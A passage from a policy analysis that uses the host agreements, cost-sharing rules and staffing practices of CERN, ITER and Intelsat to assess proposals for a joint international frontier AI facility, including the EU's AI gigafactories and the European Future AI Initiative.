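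The host usually promises services as well. Under an annex to ITER's treaty, the host provides land free of charge, a road from the port near Marseille that can bear the heaviest components, and an international school for the children of staff. It also provides cooling for an average of 450 MW of heat, and a grid connection for 120 MW of continuous power and pulses of up to 500 MW. An AI facility would need a similar annex with larger numbers. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, for example, can draw almost nine times ITER's continuous power supply.

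France's agreement with the European Space Agency is a current example of this pattern. According to the Assemblée nationale's summary, it includes inviolable sites, tax exemptions and a duty to cooperate with the French authorities at all times.

### CERN's site across a border

In the 1960s CERN expanded from Switzerland into France. A text on Google Arts & Culture describes three agreements that the parties signed on 13 September 1965: a lease for the French land, a convention between the French and Swiss governments, and an agreement between CERN and France on CERN's legal status. CERN and France revised the status agreement on 16 June 1972, and the French Sénat (1972) approved the revision that November.

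Under the convention between the governments (Swiss Federal Council, *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement*, 1965), Swiss law applies on the Swiss side of the site and French law on the French side, except where the host agreements provide otherwise. Police may normally act only on their own side. In urgent cases they may cross the border to arrest a suspect or seize evidence, but they must hand both over to local officers and may use their weapons only in self-defence.

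When CERN's contractors work on both sides of the French-Swiss border, the country where most of a contract's work is likely to take place sets the minimum pay, working hours and safety rules for the whole job. This has been the rule since 2014. Radiation also crosses borders, and in 2010 CERN made a joint agreement with France and the Swiss Federal Council, which took effect in September 2011. Judging by CERN's *Draft Agreement between the Government of the French Republic*, it covers radiation protection and the safety of CERN's facilities.

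The same questions would be more serious for an AI facility with linked data centres in several countries. A police search of one data centre could yield a complete copy of the model's weights, whereas French police searching their side of CERN could not remove the accelerator. The whole project would therefore be only as well protected as its weakest host agreement allowed, so members should want the same text in every host country.

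### ITER and French safety law

France hosts ITER but is not itself a member. It takes part through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which the treaty calls the host party. France and ITER therefore signed a separate agreement on 7 November 2007. It entered into force on 9 April 2008, nearly seventeen months after the members signed the founding treaty. If the European Union joined an AI facility on behalf of its member states, the project would likewise need separate commitments from the host state, which controls the local police and grid.

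France's agreement with ITER, the *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008), gives it much the same protections as CERN has. But ITER is a nuclear installation, and Article 14 of its founding treaty obliges it to observe French law on public and occupational health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, nuclear substances, the environment and protection from malicious acts. Under Article 12, ITER's immunities do not reduce this duty.

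ITER's premises in France are inviolable, but its agreement with France allows surprise inspections by having the director-general consent in advance. The two sides agree on periodic programmes that set a minimum and maximum number of inspections, some announced and some not. For nuclear safety, the initial range was five to ten a year. The agreement presumes the director-general's consent to these visits, as well as to visits during a fire or after inspectors have found an irregularity that ITER has yet to correct. Any other visit requires the director-general's actual consent. The ITER Organization lists further protocols on labour inspections and classified French information.

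France can also halt ITER's operations. Under Article 12 of the annex, French authorities first notify ITER of the corrections they consider necessary. If the two sides find no solution within a set time, the authorities may impose protective measures, and in an emergency they may order ITER to suspend operations. They can act immediately if the danger is serious and imminent.

In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator used its ordinary licensing powers to delay ITER. It refused to let the project begin welding the reactor's vacuum vessel together, because of open questions about radiation shielding and misshapen components. The United States, China and Russia were paying for the reactor, but the French regulator alone made the decision.

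This arrangement makes sense for a reactor, since an accident would first hurt people in Provence, and France is best placed to protect them. The same reasoning applies to an AI data centre's diesel generators, cooling water and fire risks. It applies much less to the model, which could do harm anywhere in the world, so the host has no better claim than any other member to judge its safety. Founders could give the host authority over the building and the organisation authority over the model. Their authority would sometimes overlap, because the quickest way to stop a dangerous training run may be to cut the power to the building.

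### Intelsat in Washington

Intelsat needed much less from its hosts. It had its headquarters in Washington, and its headquarters agreement with the United States took effect on 24 November 1976 (INTELSAT, 1978), almost four years after its permanent treaty (INTELSAT, 1971) took effect on 12 February 1973. Article XV of the treaty obliged every member to grant appropriate immunities, and the members other than the United States negotiated a separate protocol for this purpose in 1978.

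Intelsat's members owned the satellites together, but most of the equipment on the ground belonged to national post offices and telephone companies, which owned the ground stations in their own countries. A government that seized a ground station would have gained a large antenna, and the other members could have cut it off from the network. Seizing an AI data centre, however, might give a government everything that the organisation had made. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" bases its ownership and voting on Intelsat's, but ITER would be a better model for hosting.

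American law poses a further difficulty. Many international organisations in the United States rely on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which allows the president to grant, limit or withdraw immunities by executive order. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian fishermen and farmers sued an arm of the World Bank over a coal-fired power station it had financed. The Supreme Court held that the Act gives organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover all commercial activity. An organisation that sold access to its models from American data centres would constantly engage in commercial activity there. Its members would need a treaty with explicit immunities that no president could remove by executive order.

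### What the AI proposals say about host consent

MAGIC would put its facility in a neutral country such as Singapore but includes no host agreement. This omission matters because the facility would be the world's only frontier AI developer. If Singapore had powers like those France has under Article 14, one small country would regulate that developer. Without them, Singapore would have to accept a facility that its sponsors consider extremely dangerous and that its own officials could not enter.

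MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, goes further by including a draft treaty in plain English. The draft specifies where the computing power would be located, but it has no clauses on immunities, inviolable premises, host-state safety law or how a member would withdraw. MacAskill calls the note work in progress, and a first draft can safely omit customs duties. The lack of immunities and exit rules is more serious because they concern the danger that worries him most, an American takeover of the data centres.

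Under the draft, the project would contract the development of AGI to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Immunity normally covers the organisation but not its contractors, which remain subject to local law, as they do at CERN. American officials could therefore serve a court order on a contractor even if they could not enter the project's own offices.

The draft also treats enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent, so it could veto any measure against its own breach. Switzerland and CERN avoided this problem by letting either side take a dispute to a three-member tribunal instead of the council. Each side appoints one member, and those two choose the tribunal's president. If they cannot agree, the president of the International Court of Justice makes the choice.

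### Clauses that a physics laboratory did not need

Chips are one of several matters that an AI host agreement would have to cover but that CERN and ITER could leave out or treat briefly. American export rules continue to apply to advanced chips after they leave the United States, and a licence can restrict who uses them and where. Under Article 20 of ITER's treaty, no member has to transfer equipment against its own export laws, which protects the supplier but not the facility. An AI facility would need a licence in the organisation's own name for the working life of the chips, with a notice period before any change. The supplier state would probably want to check that the chips were still there. ITER's inspection programme is a good model for these visits, although the inspectors would come from another member instead of the host.

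The host would have to make a much larger commitment on electricity than ITER's host did. ITER's host must ensure that work on the grid connection never interrupts the 120 MW supply, but the annex has no rule for a national shortage. CERN faced one during the European energy crisis of 2022, when it agreed to start its winter shutdown two weeks early and to reduce its operations by a fifth the following year. A two-week stop would lengthen a 90-day training run by about 16 per cent. Engineers could resume from the last saved copy of the model and lose little work, but a host that decides when to cut the power could control how fast the project proceeds.

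The best precedent on electricity supply is the 1947 agreement between the United Nations and the United States on the UN headquarters in New York. It requires American authorities to treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential government agencies if public services fail. That promise is easy to make for an office building, but for an AI facility that uses as much power as San Diego, keeping it could mean blacking out homes to continue a training run, which few governments would do for long.

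Police will sometimes have good reason to want data from the facility, for instance if someone has used its model to plan a crime. CERN and ITER have inviolable archives but must help the host administer justice, and that arrangement has been enough for laboratories. An AI facility might also hold millions of users' conversations, and a warrant for some of them should not give officials access to the model's weights. The agreement could define the weights as archives that no official may copy, and set up a separate procedure for requests about particular users.

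The agreement would also have to bind contractors and their home governments. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require an American company to hand over data it controls abroad, so a promise from Canada would not stop a warrant from an American court. The Swiss Federal Council's agreement with CERN covers property no matter who holds it. That is the right wording for contractors, but the United States would also have to accept it.

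The Swiss and French agreements both forbid requisition, but Article 26 of the Swiss agreement lets the government take all useful precautions for Switzerland's security. It only has to contact CERN as quickly as circumstances permit and agree on how to protect CERN's interests. Article V of the French-Swiss convention also lets the civil and military authorities judge what security requires. The security exception did little harm in 1955 because the Swiss army had no use for a particle accelerator. It could matter more for an AI facility, since a government at war could find a frontier model very useful.

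The exception for an AI site would have to be much narrower. The host could have the right to guard, isolate or switch off the site, but not to run the chips for its own purposes or copy the weights. Article 20 of ITER's treaty is helpful here because it limits members to peaceful uses of whatever they receive through the project. A determined host could still break these rules, so MacAskill adds technical safeguards.

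ITER is most useful as a precedent for emergency shutdown. The founders of an AI facility could copy the French procedure almost word for word, but they would struggle to define what should trigger it. A nuclear inspector can compare a radiation dose with a legal limit, whereas nobody has agreed on a measurement that shows when a model in training has become dangerous. A vague definition would let the host threaten a shutdown to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, and a strict one might keep it from acting during a real emergency.

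A fair compromise would let the host stop a run immediately, but require it to justify the decision to an independent panel within days and pay for the lost time if the panel disagreed. The payment has a partial precedent at ITER, where France bears the extra cost if a change in French law makes the reactor more expensive to dismantle, except where the change follows international standards.

Liability for a model's actions has hardly any precedent in these treaties. Someone hit by an ITER van can sue in a French court, because the host agreement excludes motor accidents from ITER's immunity. Other victims have to rely on Article 15 of the founding treaty, which requires ITER to compensate them where it is legally liable but does not waive its immunity. The council must approve the compensation arrangements unanimously. The members are not liable themselves, and if the compensation exceeds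 the budget and the insurance, they can pay more only by unanimous agreement. Switzerland accepts no international responsibility for what CERN does on Swiss soil.

These rules are adequate when accidents are likely to be small or local, but they would be quite inadequate if an attacker used a stolen model to disable hospitals in a dozen countries that had never joined the project. Space law is closer to what is needed. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object pays for the damage it causes on the ground, regardless of fault. An international organisation that has accepted the convention has the same duty. If the organisation does not pay within six months of a claim being settled, the victim's government can claim from the organisation's member states. A rule like this might deter some states from joining an AI facility, but it would give those that joined a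 strong reason to care about safety. The host would probably ask to pay no more than the other members, which seems fair as long as it has no more control over the model than they do.

The last of these clauses covers the host's withdrawal, and the precedents differ widely. If talks on revising Switzerland's agreement with CERN fail, either side can end it on two years' notice, and the French-Swiss convention would lapse on the same day. A member could leave Intelsat within months, as the Republic of China did when it gave notice in September 1976 and was out by 10 December, according to a note in the United Nations treaty series. At ITER, every party except the host party may withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years. France has agreed to host ITER for as long as the treaty lasts, initially 35 years.

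Three months is too short to replace a large data centre. Two years might be enough, but at the current doubling rate the largest sites would be almost eleven times bigger by then. ITER's rule is the best one for an AI facility, with one change. When its experiments are over, ITER hands the reactor to France, along with a fund for dismantling it. The other members are presumably glad to be rid of a worn-out radioactive machine, but a data centre's chips and weights would still be valuable, so an AI agreement should oblige the organisation to remove or destroy them before the host gets the site back.

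### Data embassies

A few governments already allow data embassies, sites where a foreign state keeps data on their territory under its own legal control. Estonia has stored copies of its essential government databases in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonian consent. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would also let companies run commercial data centres in the kingdom under the law of a foreign state. The Saudi communications regulator published the draft for comment in April 2025, and it was still a draft at the end of that year. A joint facility could have inviolable premises too, but a data embassy works because a single guest state supplies a complete legal system and is responsible for what happens inside. A facility with many members has no legal system of its own, which is why CERN relies on Swiss and French law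 for matters its own rules do not cover. If the members of an AI facility in Saudi Arabia chose Dutch law, for example, they would depend less on Saudi courts and more on Dutch ones.

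## Who pays, and where the chips and computing time come from

Chips make up most of the cost of a frontier AI site, while land, which ITER's host provides free of charge, is a small part. Newer chips overtake older ones within a few years, so the members of a joint facility would need a rule for ongoing payments as well as a first payment. CERN, ITER and Intelsat each used a different rule.

### How CERN, ITER and Intelsat divided the cost

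CERN charges its members according to their means. With some adjustments, each pays in proportion to its national income, averaged over several recent years:

member's payment = total contributions × member's national income ÷ all members' national income

Germany pays the largest share of CERN's budget, about a fifth of roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year. A country that joins late also makes a special payment towards the equipment that earlier members have already bought.

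Under this formula, what a country gets doesn't depend on how much it pays. A Portuguese physicist can join an experiment on much the same terms as a German one, although Germany pays more. This is good for science, but finance ministries tend to compare what they pay with what they get, and they watch how many contracts go to their own countries' companies. CERN's purchasing rules favour bidders from countries that have won few contracts.

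The formula also makes the budget steady but hard to raise. In 1996 Germany, which was still paying for reunification, pressed for lower contributions, and the members cut the budget just as CERN was preparing to build the Large Hadron Collider. When the collider's costs rose in 2001, CERN cut spending on its other programmes and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank. CERN could build slowly because the US Congress had cancelled the only larger planned collider in 1993, but an AI facility that had to compete with private companies would need to build faster.

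ITER's members pay mostly in kind, with about nine tenths of construction contributions arriving as finished components. The members agreed in advance what each component was worth, and the member supplying it is credited with that value whatever it spends. During construction, the European Union covers about 45 per cent of the cost and the other six members cover about 9 per cent each. The EU pays more because it gets most of the jobs and local contracts, and its share falls to 34 per cent once the reactor is operating.

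In-kind payment benefits countries that want to learn how to make difficult things, and parliaments approve it more easily because the money goes to domestic companies. The arrangement has also survived serious political conflict. Russia shipped a large magnet to ITER in late 2022, months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But ITER's managers cannot easily replace a member that falls behind. For the 2008 fiscal year, Congress approved only about $10 million of the $160 million the White House requested for the American contribution.

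Assembling the parts has been even harder. The reactor's vacuum vessel is a ring-shaped steel chamber made of nine sectors, four from South Korea and five from Europe. The edges of the first sectors deviated from the design, so the welding machines could not join them as planned. Engineers also found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which protect the magnets from heat. In 2023 workers had to lift an assembled section weighing more than a thousand tonnes back out of the reactor pit for repairs. The central organisation was responsible for the machine but had not bought its parts, and each supplier answered mainly to its own government's ITER agency.

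Members of an AI facility could contribute computing time in the same way, but they would face a similar problem. Suppose one country supplies 5,000 new chips and another supplies 5,000 older ones that work half as fast. If every chip receives the same amount of data at each training step, the new chips have to wait for the old ones, and the whole cluster does no more work than the 5,000 new chips would alone. Engineers can recover much of the loss by giving the slower chips less work, but they also have to adapt the software to each manufacturer's hardware.

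If members earned a fixed credit for every hour of chip time, they would be tempted to contribute their oldest chips and keep the best. An Nvidia A100, the company's leading AI chip of 2020, performs fewer than a third as many operations per second as the newer H100. The founders could avoid this problem by crediting useful operations instead of hours, and by requiring that contributed chips be available together.

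Intelsat tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. Under the permanent treaty, a member that accounted for a tenth of the traffic owned about a tenth of the organisation and paid about a tenth of its capital costs. Intelsat recalculated the shares every year, with a minimum of 0.05 per cent, and members bought or sold part of their stakes as their use changed. Members also paid for the service, and Intelsat returned the revenue to them as investors. For many years it aimed for a return of about 14 per cent.

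This is a fair rule for a business. Heavy users have good reason to invest, and small countries do not have to pay for capacity they will never need. It also adjusts without a new treaty. The United States' share fell from 61 per cent in 1964 to about a quarter by the early 1980s, as other countries made more calls.

The rule has two weaknesses that would matter in AI. In 1964 there was no traffic to measure, so the founders had to rely on forecasts, and an AI facility would have to do the same until it had finished its first model. Intelsat also charged everyone the same price for the same kind of service, so busy routes across the Atlantic subsidised quiet ones to poorer countries. This made it easy for private competitors to undercut Intelsat on the profitable routes. AI companies could similarly undercut a joint facility that charged poorer members below cost.

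A mix of cash and contributed computing time would probably work best. Members should fund the main cluster in cash, so that one team can buy matching equipment and replace a supplier that delivers late. They could still contribute computing time for experiments and for running finished models, where slow or incompatible machines cause fewer problems. User fees could gradually replace members' contributions once the facility had something to sell.

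### What the proposals would cost

The Centre for Future Generations asks for €35 billion over three years. That is almost €12 billion a year, about eight times CERN's annual budget and 6 per cent of the European Union's. The sum looks roughly adequate for the 200,000 superchips in its plan. HSBC analysts estimated in 2024 that each would sell for $60,000 to $70,000, which puts the total for the chips at $12 billion to $14 billion. The rest would have to cover buildings, networks, electricity, staff and the first replacements for outdated chips.

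The Oxford blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. A run costs less than a cluster because the same chips can later train other models. The blueprint cautions that these projections are uncertain. Neither figure is a full laboratory budget. Researchers test many ideas on smaller models before a large run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on work other than the final training of the models it released. A partnership that raised $6.6 billion could therefore pay for one run but would have little left for the experiments needed to plan it.

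If members divided the cost of the $20.6 billion cluster by the rules of the three precedents, the largest payer would owe very different amounts:

| Rule | Largest payer under the precedent | Its share | Its part of a $20.6 billion cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN: national income | Germany | About 20% | $4.1 billion |
| ITER: negotiated, larger for the host | European Union | About 45% | $9.4 billion |
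| Intelsat: expected or actual use | United States (1964) | 61% | $12.6 billion |

MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would need much more, because its training runs might be three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. If the Oxford projection is about right for the size of ordinary runs, and costs grow in proportion, a single run in 2028 would cost $20 billion to $66 billion. A cluster enlarged by the same factors would cost $62 billion to $206 billion. Bulk discounts might lower these costs, but such a large, sudden order could just as easily raise chip prices.

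Companies already spend on this scale. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). The European plan's three-year budget equals about twenty days of the four companies' planned investment, at $1.15 to the euro. The most expensive version of MacAskill's cluster would cost slightly less than Amazon plans to invest in 2026.

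The comparison is somewhat unfair to the joint projects. Much of the companies' investment pays for cloud services, running models for millions of people and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. A joint facility that only trained models would need none of this. But the companies' customers also help pay for the next generation of chips, while a facility without customers would have to ask its members' parliaments for more money every two or three years. Even governments concerned mainly with safety therefore have good reason to consider earning revenue as Intelsat did.

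Raising the money does not guarantee delivery either, because chip factories take years to build and large buyers reserve their output in advance. Belfield proposes that the members of his Allied Public-Private Partnership commit to buying a large quantity of chips before they are made, which would give manufacturers a reason to expand. This method has worked in public health. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers built capacity to supply them. But vaccine makers had few other buyers in those countries. Chip makers already have more orders than they can fill, so Belfield's commitment would do more to reserve chips for the partnership than to create a market for them.

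### Chips from the United States

Outside China, nearly all the chips that could train a competitive model are designed by American companies, mostly Nvidia, AMD and Google. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, using Dutch machines and South Korean memory. American export rules cover certain chips made abroad with American technology or software, so the US government can block a shipment from Taiwan to France even if the chips never pass through the United States.

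The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 showed how this power could affect a joint facility. It let eighteen allies and partners buy advanced chips fairly freely but limited most other countries. Each country in this middle group had a basic allowance of about 50,000 H100-class chips over three years, with more available to approved companies. The group included Singapore, MAGIC's suggested host, and Switzerland, CERN's host, as well as Poland and Luxembourg, which are in the EU's single market. All four would have needed special permission for a large site. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, just before most of it took effect. A facility that has to plan its purchases years ahead could not rely on either the limits or their removal.

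At a summit in Paris in December 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) also describes plans by BMW, Siemens, Airbus and the Dutch equipment maker ASML for large chip design centres. These centres are to design processors for cars, aircraft and robots, so they will do little for frontier AI training in the near future.

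Meanwhile, Europe continues to buy American chips. Its LUMI AI Factory, a publicly funded supercomputer due to start work in 2027, will cost €387.8 million and run entirely on AMD processors, according to Rißka, in *LUMI AI Factory*. In a joint trade statement with Washington in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. At the same exchange rate, $40 billion is about the whole budget of the Centre for Future Generations' plan.

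To reduce this dependence, the Oxford blueprint favours computing that the members own and host themselves, even though the chips come from abroad. This helps because chips already installed in a French data centre, for example, would keep working even if the US government cancelled the next delivery, whereas a foreign cloud company can quickly close an account.

A facility that owns its chips could not run on them forever, because chips fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it traced 148 interruptions in 54 days to faulty chips. If every one of those faults had ruined a chip, the cluster would have lost about 6 per cent of its chips a year. A facility with spares could keep running for some time at that rate. The bigger danger is falling behind competitors with newer chips, so ownership protects a training run that is under way much better than it protects the project's long-term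 position.

Members such as the Netherlands and Japan might deter Washington from cutting the project off altogether by threatening a counter-embargo, but that would be too damaging to use against ordinary licensing rules. It would be safer to negotiate the licence before buying the buildings, and to ask that it cover several generations of chips. Intelsat for AGI could get such terms more easily than the other plans, because the United States would be a member and would host half the chips. The bridge powers in the Oxford blueprint would be asking Washington to supply a competitor to American companies. American chip makers would probably support them, but American AI laboratories might not.

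### The EU's gigafactories

The largest public programme that leaders have compared to CERN is the European Union's plan for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training models. When von der Leyen announced the plan in February 2025, she called the partnership behind it "akin to a CERN for AI". The European Commission (2025) planned four sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, around four times as many as the AI factories it was then setting up.

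The plan now includes more sites but less public money. On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened a call for up to seven gigafactories. The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors another €20 billion. The Commission had originally wanted to invest €20 billion itself, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. Only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. Together, the seven sites would more than double the computing power available for AI in the EU.

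The public money would work mainly as a guaranteed order. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, and eighteen member states would jointly buy access to computing power at the winning sites. The EU would contribute at most €500 million per site in one category and €1 billion per site in the other, spread over two phases of development. Companies, universities, start-ups and public authorities could use the machines. This resembles Belfield's advance commitment, except that governments would reserve computing time instead of buying chips.

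Three weeks before the first deadline of 12 November 2026, the Commission had received no bids for the AI gigafactories, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The Commission moved the deadline to 3 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the Commission then gave bidders for medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, and later moved the deadline for larger sites again, to 30 December 2026. It still hopes to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction that year.

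The delay came despite strong interest. The Commission had expected four or five candidates when it first asked who might take part, but received 77 proposals covering 60 locations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the postponement "very regrettable" but said member states had asked for more time to arrange their financing and contracts. She told reporters in Lisbon she hoped to start the projects within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

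Some bidders are losing patience. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech bid at the company České Radiokomunikace, complained to Lupa.cz that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional. His complaint is fair, but a government that promises to buy computing power for years needs a contract that its parliament will honour. In the Spanish bid, the national government, the Catalan government, a bank, a construction company, a telephone company and an AI start-up all have to agree.

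When the call opened, the Commission wanted the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). If construction starts in late 2027, that leaves less than a year to build the first ones. Developers have built large data centres that fast, but only where they already had the power, permits and chips. To help bidders get chips, the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The letters may secure a bidder a place in the queue, but they do not oblige the American government to grant an export licence.

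Even if the sites are finished on time, they would probably be well behind the leaders. Divided equally among seven sites, €30 billion is about €4.3 billion ($4.9 billion) each, less than a quarter of the Oxford projection for a leading cluster in 2028. The whole programme could buy one leading cluster with about $14 billion left over, so the division into seven rules out a frontier site more than the total budget does. Seven medium-sized sites may still be better for hospitals, manufacturers and universities, which mostly need to adapt and run models. To train a model that could compete with the best, the EU would do better to build one or two sites.

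The gigafactories also differ from CERN in who controls them. The companies and public bodies in each winning consortium would run its site, and customers would decide what to train there. Nobody has proposed a council of states for them that would choose a common model, employ the researchers or stop a dangerous run. The gigafactories are subsidised infrastructure with governments as major customers, not a joint facility. But a joint facility could rent one, which might save it several years of construction.

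The Commission also compares a smaller programme, RAISE, to CERN. It launched RAISE, a network meant to give scientists computing power, data and training in AI, as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. That would pay for less than 2 per cent of the leading training run in the Oxford projection. The amount is more reasonable for RAISE's intended users, who are scientists applying AI in fields such as medicine and climate research.

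### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which comes closer to a shared laboratory. The Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes it as pooling public computing capacity and private investment, with the European Commission's support. President Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, presented it at the Paris summit where von der Leyen spoke about restricted technology.

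EFAI will have two parts, a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC) and a non-profit laboratory. An EDIC is a type of legal body that lets EU members run a digital project together. The states are preparing this one to pool computing capacity from the member states and the EU, and other states may join it. It will also own shares in the laboratory, which will be incorporated as a European company. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them, according to Libnanews.

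Under this structure, the states will own at least part of the organisation that does the research, which solves a problem that the gigafactories leave open. The structure is also much simpler than CERN's. A company under EU law needs no new treaty, so the founders can start quickly, but it lacks the immunities that CERN and ITER have. Those immunities matter little for a laboratory that intends to publish its work, though they would matter more if EFAI ever trained a model that its members wanted to keep secret.

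The founders put the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, of which private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* puts the pledge at more than €800 million and attributes all of it to AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. Libnanews describes the two only as among the founding partners. In both accounts the pledge combines money, computing time and help from engineers, and the announcement does not specify how much of it is cash.

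EFAI has therefore adopted ITER's method of payment but not its agreed list of values. If AMD contributes time on its own chips, someone must decide whether to value each hour at the price AMD charges customers or at the much lower cost of providing it. The laboratory could also come to rely on AMD's software and find it expensive to switch later. Neither problem justifies refusing the gift, but the founders should publish the valuation before they compare the €800 million with anyone else's budget.

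The seven states have not yet promised their own main contribution. They are considering 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip most used for AI, for five years. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals the continuous use of about 11,400 chips:

100,000,000 GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 11,400 chips

How much training this allows depends on the chips. If they are all H100s, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and the laboratory uses 40 per cent of that capacity, a year's allowance comes to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP:

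11,400 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. EFAI would need its entire allowance for about three and a half years to match that, leaving nothing for experiments. Training a model the size of GPT-4, at Belfield's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would take about seven weeks. Europe could do interesting research with this much computing power, but it could not keep up with the leading companies.

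The total would be higher with newer chips and below 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year with A100s, which some of Europe's public supercomputers still use. The calculation also assumes that all the chips are available together. A hundred universities each lending a hundred chips could supply most of the hours without being able to train one large model. The launch document does not list the sites or each state's share of the hours, so nobody can yet tell which of these cases is closest.

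The states' computing hours could easily be worth more than the private pledge, which averages about $184 million a year. At $2 to $3 an hour, a common price for renting an H100 in 2025, 100 million hours a year would be worth $200 million to $300 million. The announcement has attracted attention for the private money, while the states' contribution is still under study.

EFAI's scientific plans fit these limits fairly well. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes its purpose as work on frontier AI models. The founders want to research new learning methods, simulation, tools for scientists and models that predict how a physical scene will change after an action. They do not plan to build another chatbot. A laboratory with a few thousand chips can test a new method on small models and leave the expensive scaling to others. If the method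 worked, though, the companies with the largest clusters would be best placed to exploit it, especially as EFAI intends to practise open science. The founders also hope to create start-ups from the results, and have not yet settled the licences for the laboratory's publications and models.

The next steps are to choose a director, set up the consortium and the company, and reserve the computing time. An advisory committee, including Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network and Piotr Sankowski of the Polish research institute IDEAS, will help choose the director and set the rules for sharing public computing. The organisers plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027 and to announce further contributors then.

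## Who could work there, and what they could see

Governments that pay for a joint facility will expect it to employ their citizens, but any employee could leak its secrets. Ho and colleagues describe three ways this could happen at an international safety project that studies companies' models. Someone could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design and training to build another one.

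Weights are the easiest of these secrets to guard because they make a large file. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 16 trillion bits. If engineers limited all traffic leaving the building to a million bits a second, a thief would need about half a year to send them out:

16 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 1.6 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 185 days

The same file fits on a portable disk, so guards would also have to search people at the door. A training method may fit on a few pages or in someone's memory, where no guard can find it. A facility therefore has to protect its methods mainly by choosing staff carefully and limiting what each person learns.

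### CERN's visitors and the break with Russia

CERN mostly avoids the problem by having few secrets. Article II of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out work for military requirements and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. Article III lets member states withhold information for security reasons, and Article VI bars staff from taking instructions from any government.

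This openness allows CERN to admit thousands of people it does not employ. Most physicists who use its machines are "users", whose salaries are paid by a university or institute elsewhere. CERN (2025) lists 7,704 users from institutes in member states at the end of 2024, 602 from associate members, 2,330 from the observer countries Japan and the United States, and 1,770 from countries with cooperation agreements. The total was 12,406, compared with about 2,700 staff. Institutes in the United States, which is not a member, sent 2,101 users, more than those of any member state.

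Russia was not a member either, but it had observer status and a five-year cooperation agreement that renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. CERN suspended the observer status two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In December 2023 the council decided to let the cooperation agreement and a similar one with Belarus expire. CERN (2023) announced that cooperation would end on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and on 30 November 2024 for Russia.

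Estimates of how many people this affected vary widely. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) near Moscow, which is formally an international organisation and has its own agreement with CERN. Two months before the deadline, The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024) reported that about 500 people would lose access. The day before the deadline, blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) gave a figure of fewer than 350, most of whom did not live in Geneva. These figures are compatible because scientists had been leaving or changing employers for more than two years. Probably far fewer than 500 people had to relocate.

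CERN ended the remaining contracts automatically and required their holders to return their Swiss and French residence cards. They could ask for two more months to settle their affairs. CERN's *Changes in institute affiliation* explained how to apply for asylum. About 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Managers had given priority to people who were essential to the experiments or could not safely return to Russia, some of whom had signed statements against its government. About 100 doctoral students kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. Physics Today reported that CERN and its partners also had to replace Russian contributions of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and 50 million for upgrades.

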